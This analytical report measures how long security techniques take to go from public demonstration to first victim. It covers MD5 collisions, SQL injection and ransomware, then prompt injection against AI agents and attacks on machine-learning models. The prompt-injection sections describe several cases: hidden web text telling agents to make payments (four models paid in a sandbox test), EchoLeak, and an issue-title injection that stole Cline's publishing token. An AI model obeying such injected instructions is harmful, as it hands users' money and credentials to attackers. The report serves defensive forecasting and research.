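MD5 is a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites and software publishers, used to sign the MD5 fingerprint of each certificate they issued. If someone makes two certificates with the same fingerprint (a collision), the signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. Cryptographers produced the first MD5 collisions in 2004, but those had little practical use. On 30 December 2008, *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) presented a forged certificate authority that web browsers would have trusted.

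Defenders reacted unusually fast. According to Stevens, every affected certificate authority abandoned MD5 within hours. Microsoft barred certificate authorities from using it from 15 January 2009. But CWI (2012), the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, found that Microsoft had overlooked one of its own licensing services, which still signed with MD5. The makers of the Flame spyware used that service to forge a certificate and disguise Flame as a genuine Windows update.

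Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) shows that the forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010. Security researchers announced the discovery of Flame on 28 May 2012. Nobody has published when the false update first infected a computer, so the lag from published attack to first victim is between 14 and 41 months. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, mention signs that a version of Flame was active as early as 2007. Any infections before the forgery must have had another cause, so they don't count towards this technique.

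It is also uncertain whether the 2008 demonstration led to the attack. Flame's makers did not use the method that Stevens and his colleagues had published, and CWI thinks they may have begun developing their own method before the team released its program in June 2009. The lag between the two events is therefore not necessarily the time the attackers took to react.

The first victim of SQL injection is harder to date than the technique's publication. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) described the technique on 25 December 1998. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000), by the same hacker, reported on 3 February 2000 that he had used database commands against a live security website. Counting that as the first victim would give a lag of 13 months, but a researcher's account of his own break-in does not establish a loss. The US Federal Trade Commission's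 2003 complaint against the clothing company Guess provides a firmer case. It states that a visitor used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers in February 2002. There were probably earlier victims, since few companies at that time had to disclose break-ins.

The lag for extortion by encryption is negative if we count any form of it, and about ten years if we count only the public-key version that Adam Young and Moti Yung presented in May 1996. In December 1989, somebody mailed out thousands of floppy disks that hid and scrambled the names of files on the recipients' computers and demanded payment to a post office box in Panama. In Young and Yung's version, the key that locks the files can't unlock them, so victims can't recover the unlocking key by examining the malware. Criminals had adopted that version by 2006, in a program called Gpcode.

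### What separated the techniques

Package-name confusion spread quickly because it cost almost nothing to try and bug bounties offered a legal reward. SS7 was much harder to get into. Wired reported in 2017 that access cost a few million dollars on the underground market, although criminals could also hack their way in or bribe an insider. Enea stressed in 2014 that an attacker also needed considerable technical skill. A state that wants to listen to particular people can justify spending that much, but thieves can justify it only if many bank accounts depend on codes sent by text.

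Flame shows how many resources a well-funded attacker will commit to an attack. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that one attempt at the collision took about 40,000 hours of processor time, or three days on 560 processor cores, which a university group could have managed. But the attackers probably needed many attempts, because each one had to reach the licensing service at almost exactly the right moment. Alexander Sotirov, a leader of the 2008 demonstration, estimated in *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* that the forgery cost 10 to 100 times as much as his team's.

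An attack can also become profitable long after it is first demonstrated. Young and Yung's scheme for extortion by encryption worked on paper in 1996, but criminals still needed a way to collect the ransom without being traced. A forecaster who considered only whether the encryption worked would have missed this key obstacle. CryptoLocker, which spread in 2013, took payment in bitcoin and prepaid vouchers, and extortion by encryption grew into a large criminal business over the following years.

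For most of the techniques without victims, attackers have an easier way to get the same result. Rowhammer and Spectre usually require the attacker to run code on the victim's computer, and an attacker who can do that can often steal data with ordinary malware. Car thieves can use devices that relay the signal from an owner's key. The FBI warned in 2020 that the criminal group FIN7 had mailed malicious USB devices to American companies, but these were built to imitate keyboards, so FIN7 did not need to reprogram ordinary USB sticks.

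Flame is an exception, but it helps explain the other cases. Microsoft points out that on versions of Windows older than Vista, the attackers could have signed their code without a collision, because the licensing certificates already allowed it. They needed the collision only to reach Vista and later versions as well. An expensive, difficult attack becomes worthwhile when it reaches valuable targets that a cheaper method can't.

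The number of exposed targets matters less than one might expect. Spectre affected most of the processors then in use but has no known victim, while Flame had victims even though its makers chose their targets one by one, mostly in the Middle East. Large numbers help an attacker who can repeat the same attack with little effort. The Pwnie Awards, annual prizes given by security researchers, cited reports of automated SQL injection attacks that compromised more than half a million websites.

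Detection also affects the record, because it determines when outsiders learn of a victim. Karsten Nohl, a security researcher who had publicised SS7's weaknesses since 2014, told Wired that the German thefts were the first evidence of abuse that the industry couldn't ignore. Customers notice missing money, but people usually don't notice when someone is monitoring their calls or movements. Flame's makers kept their infections few and precise, which Fillinger and Stevens suggest is one reason it escaped discovery for years. Techniques suited to spying will therefore tend to have longer recorded lags than those suited to theft, even if the first attacks come equally soon.

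These factors are easier to use for explaining past cases than for predicting new ones. With five factors and only ten techniques, almost any outcome would have had a plausible explanation. In 2015, for example, a forecaster could have argued that attacks on cars were imminent because cars were numerous, valuable and slow to receive updates. The most useful factor seems to be whether attackers already have an easier way to achieve the same result, because it explains most of the techniques without victims and a forecaster can check it on the day of the demonstration. Ten cases are too few to show how much weight it deserves.

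### How fame distorts the set

The ten techniques are a convenience sample, chosen because security specialists still talk about them. Some are famous for a spectacular demonstration, such as the one in which two researchers stopped a Jeep on a motorway with a journalist at the wheel. Others, such as extortion by encryption, are famous for the harm they did. The sample almost certainly omits dull demonstrations that never harmed anyone, and most demonstrations are probably of that kind.

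Counting only famous cases can greatly overstate how often techniques are exploited. Suppose researchers demonstrate 200 techniques, of which 20 eventually have victims. People remember 10 of those 20 because of the harm, and 10 of the other 180 because the demonstrations were striking. A forecaster who collects the 20 remembered cases would estimate that 50% of techniques are exploited, when the true share is 10%. The five out of ten in the table may be just as far off, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share of new techniques that harm someone.

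Relying on famous cases also distorts the lags, though the direction is less clear. A famous demonstration is often not the first, so measuring from it can make the lag look too short. Academic researchers presented remote attacks on a car in August 2011, nearly four years before the Jeep attack of July 2015. Quick but minor harms may also go unrecorded, which would make the typical lag look too long. Publicity can encourage attacks or help prevent them. It attracted the hundreds of imitators of Birsan's packages, but it also pushed the certificate authorities into abandoning MD5 overnight. Obscure techniques get neither response, so the famous cases would be a doubtful guide to them even if the sample were complete.

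A fairer set would include every technique from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the programme of a security conference. Engel and the MD5 team spoke at the same congress in Berlin, on 27 and 30 December 2008, and both are in the table largely because of what happened later. Searching equally hard for victims of every attack presented there, including the forgotten ones, would give the share a proper denominator. The search would take weeks, and the forgotten techniques would be the hardest part because an investigator who has never heard of a technique is unlikely to name it as the cause of a loss.

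## Prompt injection: from the first demonstration to the first victims

The earliest well-documented victim of indirect prompt injection is probably Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. Between 28 January and 9 February 2026, an intruder stole credentials that Cline used to publish new versions, almost three years after researchers first demonstrated the technique. The lag is close to the 38 months for SQL injection in the previous section. Like that figure, it is an upper limit and depends heavily on what counts as a demonstration and what counts as harm.

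### The direct and the indirect form

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after a post on Twitter showed users overriding a language model's instructions with their own. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) explains that he named it after SQL injection because a language model, too, can't reliably separate its operator's instructions from a stranger's text. In this early, direct form, the attacker types the instructions directly into the system.

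Direct prompt injection had a victim within days. On 15 September 2022, three days after Willison's post, Twitter users took over a bot that promoted remote work for the jobs site Remoteli.io. They made it post absurd statements, hundreds of people joined in, and the bot went offline that night. This case would count as "documented harm" if the term is read literally, because an identifiable owner lost a service. Few people who ask about the lag between publication and harm have such a prank in mind, so a question about that lag should specify the form of the attack and a minimum loss.

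In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant. They put instructions on a web page, and the assistant followed them when it read the page for its user. In this form of the attack, the user is the victim, and one page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it. Because Bing Chat was already a public product, the first working demonstration and the first demonstration on a real product happened in the same month.

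Later demonstrations targeted assistants with access to private data. By August 2024, researchers had extracted messages from private channels through Slack AI, and login codes through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails and documents. In June 2025, Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Copilot leak company data without the recipient clicking anything.

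EchoLeak has no known victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published it, and said it knew of no affected customers. Outsiders can't check this, because Microsoft holds the logs. Because the fix came first, nobody could use the attack after it was published. With Langflow, each server owner had to install the patch, and attackers could look for those who hadn't. If a vendor fixes a hosted AI product before the demonstration appears, a forecaster should expect almost no later exploitation of that exact flaw, although the technique may still work on other products.

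### Thirty-six cases and one payout

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven possible stages, from delivering the text to the model through to the final theft or damage, and apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In their abstract, they count at least 21 attacks with four or more stages and present them as proof that the threat is not merely theoretical. Their summary table lists 22 such attacks.

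All 22 appear to be demonstrations by researchers. They include AI worms that academics built and data leaks that security firms showed in Slack, Copilot and Google's Gemini. They show that the attacks work on real products, but none is evidence of a victim.

The attacks in the list also became more elaborate. None of the three from 2023 had four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from April 2025 onwards. These counts show how far researchers have developed the technique, and criminals may not be using attacks this elaborate.

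The only entry with a financial loss is a three-stage attack from November 2024, when somebody persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of promptware. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid to send messages, and the money was the prize for anyone who could talk the agent into releasing it. The organisers had agreed to the attempts, so this was a demonstration.

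Attackers may have used some of the 35 other attacks since, because the table records only what each attack achieved when it first appeared. Twenty-one of the 36 cases were less than a year old when the paper came out. The list could still become a useful reference class if somebody searched for later victims of every entry. Even then, it would overstate the share of ordinary demonstrations that are exploited, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases.

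### Malicious prompts on web pages

Four companies published evidence from the open web between March and July 2026. They all found hostile or manipulative text, but none identified a victim.

Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March, describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring of web traffic. It also examines a page, not among the 12, that advertised military-style glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The company had first reported the page in December 2025 and believed it was the first real attack of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against an advertising platform's review system.

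Palo Alto Networks rated each case by what its author seemed to want, because defenders can rarely see which injections succeed. It therefore gave its highest rating, "critical", to a request to AI systems for a company's contact details, placed in the footer of a personal website, though no details are known to have been sent. In the company's wider data, the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). The company doesn't give the total number of cases, but these shares almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so the sample may be very small.

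Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, rather than in its customers' traffic. It first searched for typical prompt injection phrases, but most matches came from articles that explain the attack. Google therefore had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results.

Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away. Google found a small number aimed at stealing data and several that would delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. On the pages in the archive, it saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, although attackers could have copied them for free. This is the most informative result for a forecaster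 because it bears on whether published demonstrations lead to attacks.

Google also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Without the underlying counts, this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The increase also doesn't measure how many AI agents read the hostile pages or followed their instructions. The archive leaves out most social media. It also doesn't cover private emails and company documents, through which an attack like EchoLeak would arrive, because they are not on the public web.

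The security firm Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* analyses ten pages and concludes that attackers are actively weaponising the technique. Some of the pages look more like jokes or a site owner's protest than attacks: one tells AI systems to write a poem about corn, another asks them to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows", and a third is labelled "AI funnies". Others are harder to dismiss, such as a page with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, though Sewani does not identify anyone who paid.

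Sewani takes the similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying the same joke from social media would also produce it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

The companies' counts can't be added together because their lists overlap. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both list the page with the PayPal instruction, and a later list from the security firm Zscaler includes another site that Palo Alto Networks also listed.

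### Four models that paid, and a wallet with the wrong amounts

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closest to showing a loss. In one of the two campaigns it describes, hidden text on a fake documentation page for a programming library told AI agents to buy a $3 licence or transfer 0.0012 ether, a similarly small amount of cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced ten such sites to the same GitHub account.

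Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models. Four made the payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama. The test took place in a sandbox with no real money, and the agent had no spending limit, so the result counts as a demonstration that the page could work on some agents. Four in 26 is not the chance that a typical agent would pay, because some models have far more users than others and many real agents need a person's approval before they spend.

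The attacker's wallet had received payments, but SC Media confirms that none was for the small amount the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the money came from earlier attacks. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an AI agent had paid, because human visitors saw the same demand for a licence fee and could have paid it. An investigator would also need the agent's log or a statement from its owner.

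The OECD runs an online monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to classify news reports. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records the Zscaler findings as an incident with financial losses and describes the harm as "realized, not just potential", but Zscaler reported no such losses. A forecasting question judged by this entry would resolve yes based on a sandbox test and a wallet whose payments don't match. Forecasters who use the monitor should treat each entry as a pointer to the original report.

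### Cline: a stolen token

Cline's software is open source, and anyone can report a problem with it by opening an "issue" on GitHub. In December 2025 Cline's developers set up an AI agent to read and sort new issues. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could reach it. The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that an instruction in an issue's title could be the first step towards stealing the project's publishing credentials (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*).

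In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) later reconstructed the attack from public GitHub records. The dates below come from both accounts.

| Date | Event | Days since Khan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the agent | −12 |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately | −1 |
| 2 January | Khan tests the attack on a copy of the project that anyone can view | 0 |
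| 28 January | An unknown person opens an issue with a prompt injection copied from Khan's tests | 26 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw after several unanswered messages; Cline removes the agent about 30 minutes later | 38 |
| 17 February | Somebody uses a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline | 46 |

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, but that is the gap between Khan's post and the unauthorised release. The prompt injection came 12 days before the post. Cline had already removed the agent before the release, so whoever published it must have obtained the token earlier.

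The lag to the attack depends on what counts as publication. Khan had not announced his tests, but the copy he used was public, and the attacker evidently found it. The lag is 26 days if a visible test counts and −12 days if only the blog post does. A forecaster who started watching on 9 February would have been too late to predict the intrusion.

The harm was real but modest. Cline told Khan that it had tried to cancel the exposed credentials on 9 February but had deleted the wrong token. The stolen one still worked on 17 February, and the unauthorised version stayed available for about eight hours. People who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026).

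Cline is therefore the clearest victim. It lost secret credentials and, for a few hours, control over what it distributed. Its users received software they hadn't asked for, but there is no evidence that they lost data or money. One company's blog post is titled *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, but a forecaster shouldn't use that figure without knowing how the machines were counted. According to the same post, Cline corrected its mistake with the token on 11 February, but Cline told Khan on 17 February that it had only just cancelled the right one.

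A strict resolver could still object to the evidence for the cause. Bargury recovered the text of the deleted issue from a public archive, but the attacker had also deleted the code that the agent was supposed to run. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's automated publishing jobs between 31 January and 3 February and thought the AI agent was the most obvious way in, but couldn't prove it. The reconstruction is convincing because the dates fit and the issue copied a working attack, but it remains an inference. In its messages, Cline confirmed that the token was stolen but didn't say how the intruder got it.

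Bargury thinks the intruder was probably looking for bug bounties, partly because the same account had just probed a test project in which the software company New Relic invited such attempts. Cline had not invited them, so the intrusion was an attack rather than research, whatever the motive, as with the PyTorch package in the previous section.

### Larger claims that are harder to date

Two other claims would matter more than the Cline case if the evidence for them were better. In February 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations by injecting malicious prompts. The executive summary of its report dates these attacks to 2025 and adds that the prompts generated commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

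CrowdStrike's announcement names none of the organisations and doesn't explain how the prompts reached the tools. An attacker who has already broken into a computer can type a request into the AI tool on it, just as he could run any other program. That attack would use AI, but the attacker would not have got in through prompt injection. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether the commands worked at all 90 organisations. The claim is good evidence that attackers were using other people's AI tools in 2025, but a forecaster can't use it to identify or date a first victim.

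The second claim is that AI agents sent $175,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker. It appears in an alert by the security company Rescana, which lists as a reference a LinkedIn post titled "Morse Code Tricked AI Agents into Wiring $175K in Crypto". The title doesn't identify the owner of the money or the date of the transfer. If the theft happened, it should be unusually easy to verify, because most cryptocurrency transfers leave a public, timestamped record. The claim is still unverified, but the wallet's address and a statement from its owner would be enough to add it to the data.

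Brodt and colleagues also mention a theft of ether from an AI trading agent as an example of financial harm, but don't count it among their 36 cases. Both thefts need checking before anyone treats Cline as the definitive first victim. The field studies end in July 2026, so a forecaster needs to search for cases from August onwards.

### The lag under each definition

The table below applies the ladder of evidence to indirect prompt injection. The first column of lags starts from the date Willison named the general technique, and the second from the date of the demonstration against Bing Chat.

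| Evidence required | Earliest dated case | Since September 2022 | Since February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content seen | Hidden instructions in academic papers, July 2025 | 34 months at most | 29 months at most |
| Attempt on a real owner's system | Cline, 28 January 2026 | 40 months at most | 35 months at most |
| Confirmed compromise and loss of credentials | Cline, 28 January to 9 February 2026 | 40 to 41 months at most | 35 to 36 months at most |
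| Theft of money, confirmed by the owner or an investigator | None established | Open | Open |

The first row relies on press coverage, cited by Palo Alto Networks, of scientists who hid instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems. If only cases with criminal intent count, the first dated ones come from Google's scan and the fake advertisement in the autumn of 2025. If CrowdStrike's 90 organisations did suffer prompt injection, the lag from the Bing Chat demonstration to the first compromise falls to 23 to 34 months.

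The lag is also shorter when the demonstration is closer to the victim's own system. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that text in a GitHub issue could make an AI coding assistant insert a hidden weakness into a program. The attack on Cline came about five months after that demonstration, and 26 days after Khan's tests on a copy of Cline itself. These two intervals and the three years from the first demonstration of prompt injection all end with the same attack, so a forecaster who expects the next variant to take three years as well would be using the wrong reference class.

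### Why victims were slow to appear

One explanation is that early AI systems could do little for an attacker. A chatbot that only summarises web pages can produce a bad summary, but it can't empty an account or delete a file. Google adds that even when an injection worked, AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. The Cline case fits this explanation, since the agent could run commands and the attack came 38 days after Cline introduced it. Researchers also turned their attention to systems that can take actions, and seven of the 21 most recent attacks in Brodt and colleagues' list involve coding assistants.

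Limited powers can't be the whole explanation. By 2024, assistants such as Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot could read confidential messages, and researchers showed that year that outsiders could extract them. That access would already be valuable to a spy or an extortionist.

Attackers could also get the same results with older techniques, whose main advantage was that they cost less. If 1,000 agents visited the fake documentation page and 15% of them paid $3 each, roughly the share in Zscaler's test, the attacker would collect $450. Ordinary phishing for a company password could bring in far more. The attacker also aimed the same demand at people, evidently to avoid depending on AI agents.

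At Cline, prompt injection may have been the easiest option, because opening an issue is free and takes minutes, and the attacker could copy a tested example. The day before, someone used the account to try to attack New Relic's project through a conventional flaw, without AI. An attacker who uses whatever works will turn to prompt injection when it is the easiest way in, so exposed agents with broad permissions should be attacked before well-guarded assistants.

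The remaining explanation is poor detection, which would make the true lag shorter than the recorded one. An owner may never notice a missing $3. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the sums may be small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Even after Khan's warning, Cline checked its past releases and told him on 11 February that its users needed to do nothing, when someone else already had its credentials. The theft became undeniable only when the intruder used the token, and Bargury could date the injection only because GitHub activity is public.

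Google's scan of the public web found few serious attempts, and undetected thefts can't explain that. The scan looked for hostile text, which is visible whether or not anyone falls victim to it, and the data-theft prompts from published research were largely absent. So the shortage of victims on the public web probably reflects a shortage of capable attacks, which is better explained by assistants' limited powers and attackers' easier alternatives. The evidence is much weaker for assistants that read private email and company files, because outsiders can't scan the messages or the logs, and a successful theft might look like the assistant's normal work.

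## Other attacks on AI models, and attacks made with them

Attacks made with AI models have tended to reach victims sooner than attacks on the models. In March 2019 a company lost money to a fraud that probably used a cloned voice, 23 months after a start-up publicly demonstrated voice cloning. Adversarial inputs, which trick a model into misreading an image or a file, had no confirmed victim after nine years of research. But spammers and fraudsters defeat machine-learning filters every day with simpler methods, and few of those cases appear in lists of attacks on AI.

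The table covers attacks on models, and "none" again means no publicly confirmed victim by the date given.

| Technique | First public demonstration | First documented harm and its source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs calculated from a model | December 2013 | None found in a search published in February 2023 | More than 9 years |
| Altered road signs | July 2017 | None known by the end of 2024 | More than 7 years |
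| Wording tricks against spam filters that learn | 2004 | In use by 2003; no first victim on record | Negative |
| Fake faces against identity checks | August 2016 | 2018; Shanghai prosecutors | 17 to 28 months |
| Poisoned training data | April 2008 | Two undated, anonymous reports in a 2022 survey | About 14 years at most, if either is genuine |
| Manipulation of a learning chatbot | None before the attack | March 2016; Microsoft's statement | Not measurable |
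| Malicious code in shared model files | March 2021 | None identified by May 2026 | More than 5 years |
| Packages under names that models invent | June 2023 | None identified by July 2026 | More than 3 years |

### Adversarial inputs

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the academic study of adversarial inputs against neural networks to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in December 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Many later methods rely on gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. Calculating gradients directly requires full access to the model.

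In July 2017 Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in about 85% of the video frames they took from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves, so the test didn't show that any car on sale would make the same mistake.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial inputs. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing filter. In July 2022 alone, the filter passed about 9,000 web pages to human experts because it could not classify them confidently. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the filter's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

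The 9,000 pages are a biased sample for this purpose because they include only pages that the filter classified with low confidence. If a carefully calculated attack had made the filter confidently classify a phishing page as harmless, the experts would not have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude only that they can't yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

Surveys of practitioners can reveal attacks that never reach a public database. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on a model, three of them by evasion and two by poisoning. Two of the evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused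 the errors on purpose. Excluding those two leaves three reports of attacks on models among the 139 respondents, or about 2%. None of the three includes a victim's name or a date, so they can't be used to measure the lag between a published attack and a documented victim.

An earlier interview study, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), states that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks in the previous three years. A forecaster shouldn't count these companies as four victims, because the best-known attack on Tesla's system in those years was a demonstration by researchers at Tencent.

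Attackers may also lack the access that research assumes. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that outsiders usually either can query a model and see its answers or have no access to it. Query-based attacks often need more queries than companies allow, but some need few, so the paper still considers all six of the attacks it studied relevant in practice.

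Newer papers demonstrate more attacks but document no victims. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests adversarial attacks on the malware detection behind Gmail, and considers the possibility that a real attacker might use trial and error instead of gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade them. That claim comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, not a new search, so it doesn't show that there were still no victims by 2026.

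### Filters that fail in ordinary ways

If any successful evasion of a machine-learning filter counts, attackers were ahead of researchers. By 2003 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past these filters, and researchers presented systematic attacks on them in 2004. The lag is therefore negative, but its exact length is unknown because nobody recorded the first person to lose money through a message that got past a filter this way.

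Phishing pages provide the best recent data. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested published detectors that compare a page's logo or appearance with those of well-known brands. The test used 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. Even with updated reference images, six of the detectors missed 34% of the pages that imitated brands they had learned.

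Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 of the missed pages by hand. For one detector, Phishpedia, 74% of the failures involved visible changes, such as a different background or a missing logo. The largest group, 19%, displayed an outdated logo, which could be carelessness rather than evasion. Other pages looked almost identical to the originals but scored below the detection threshold, many not far below it. Ji and colleagues consider this a possible sign of deliberate tuning, but the evidence is weak because any close copy that a detector misses must have scored below the threshold.

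Their experiments also suggest why phishers might not bother with gradient-based attacks. Phishpedia detected 68% of unaltered test pages with imitation web addresses. Gradient-based changes to the logos reduced this to 59%, while the most effective visible change, which required no technical skill, reduced it to 11%.

These were research detectors, and a browser or mail system may still block a page that fools one. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that got past every filter at five companies over ten months. Most came from small campaigns, which give automated filters little to learn from. Employees recognised and reported these messages, so although the companies' filters failed, the messages probably caused few losses. The sample does not include emails that fooled both the filters and the employees, which are the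 ones most likely to have victims.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) tested how well people recognise phishing pages altered to evade filters, in two studies with 470 participants. The pages included real ones that had got past a production-grade detector, and most altered pages deceived people about as well as unaltered ones. Filter evasion therefore very likely produces victims. But their losses will be reported as "phishing", and hardly anyone will investigate which filter failed or why, so a search for "adversarial" incidents will miss most of this harm.

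Attacks on identity checks leave a clearer record, because the machine itself accepts or rejects each person. In August 2016 researchers at the University of North Carolina fooled several face-login systems with 3D models built from people's online photos. According to Shanghai prosecutors, two people began using animated photographs in 2018 to pass a government tax system's face check, then issued false invoices for 500 million yuan (about $76 million). The state's loss would be smaller than the invoice total. The case became widely known only in 2021. The fraudsters used a different method from the researchers', so they may not have needed the 2016 demonstration.

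### Poisoned data and Tay

Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. In April 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless. Google later reported at least four large attempts, between late 2017 and early 2018, to mislead Gmail's filter by marking spam as legitimate mail. These attempts belong on the ladder's second rung because Google identified no loss from them.

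One of the two poisoning reports in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey is too vague to classify. In the other, staff at a partner company who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. This may have done real harm, but it has little in common with the attacks in research papers. Accidents can also look like poisoning. Another respondent described a model that got worse because one family of malware dominated its data, which the respondent blamed on a badly configured filter.

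Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon had it posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day and said a coordinated attack had exploited a specific weakness. Microsoft lost a service, so Tay meets a literal definition of documented harm, as the hijacked Remoteli.io bot did in 2022. It is less clear that users poisoned Tay, because some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told it to say, and Microsoft didn't explain the weakness in detail. If the attack counts as poisoning, it came almost eight years after the SpamBayes demonstration, but if manipulating a chatbot is a separate technique, no demonstration preceded it.

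### Model files and invented packages

People who share AI models often use file formats that can contain program code. In March 2021 the security firm Trail of Bits showed how an attacker could exploit this in machine-learning files, although programmers had known about the underlying weakness for at least a decade. In February 2024 another firm, JFrog, reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. At least one looked like a researcher's test, and JFrog identified no victim.

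HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a more clearly criminal case. On 7 May 2026 the security firm found a copy of an OpenAI model's page with instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

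The download count is weak evidence of how many victims there were. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated the figures, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also attributes some of the downloads to them. HiddenLayer watched the malware send data from a test machine but did not name anyone whose data had been stolen. The malicious code was in an ordinary script alongside the model, so even a confirmed victim would not have been attacked with the technique Trail of Bits demonstrated.

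Criminals who use AI as bait have had at least one well-documented victim. US prosecutors announced in May 2025 that a California man had agreed to plead guilty to hacking a Disney employee. He had published a program, advertised as an AI art generator, that gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. In 2024 he used that access to take about 1.1 terabytes of data from Disney's internal Slack channels. This case would count for a question about "malware disguised as an AI tool" but not for one about "malware in a model file".

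Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) credits the security researcher Bar Lanyado with documenting this in 2023, two years before the attack was named "slopsquatting". Lanyado later registered a harmless package under a name that a model had invented.

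The closest known call came in January 2026, when Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido found that instructions for AI coding agents in 237 code repositories referred to a package that did not exist, react-codeshift. He registered the name, and the package then received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions. If an attacker had registered it first, these agents would have installed the attacker's code, but at that rate the attacker would have waited a long time for a valuable target.

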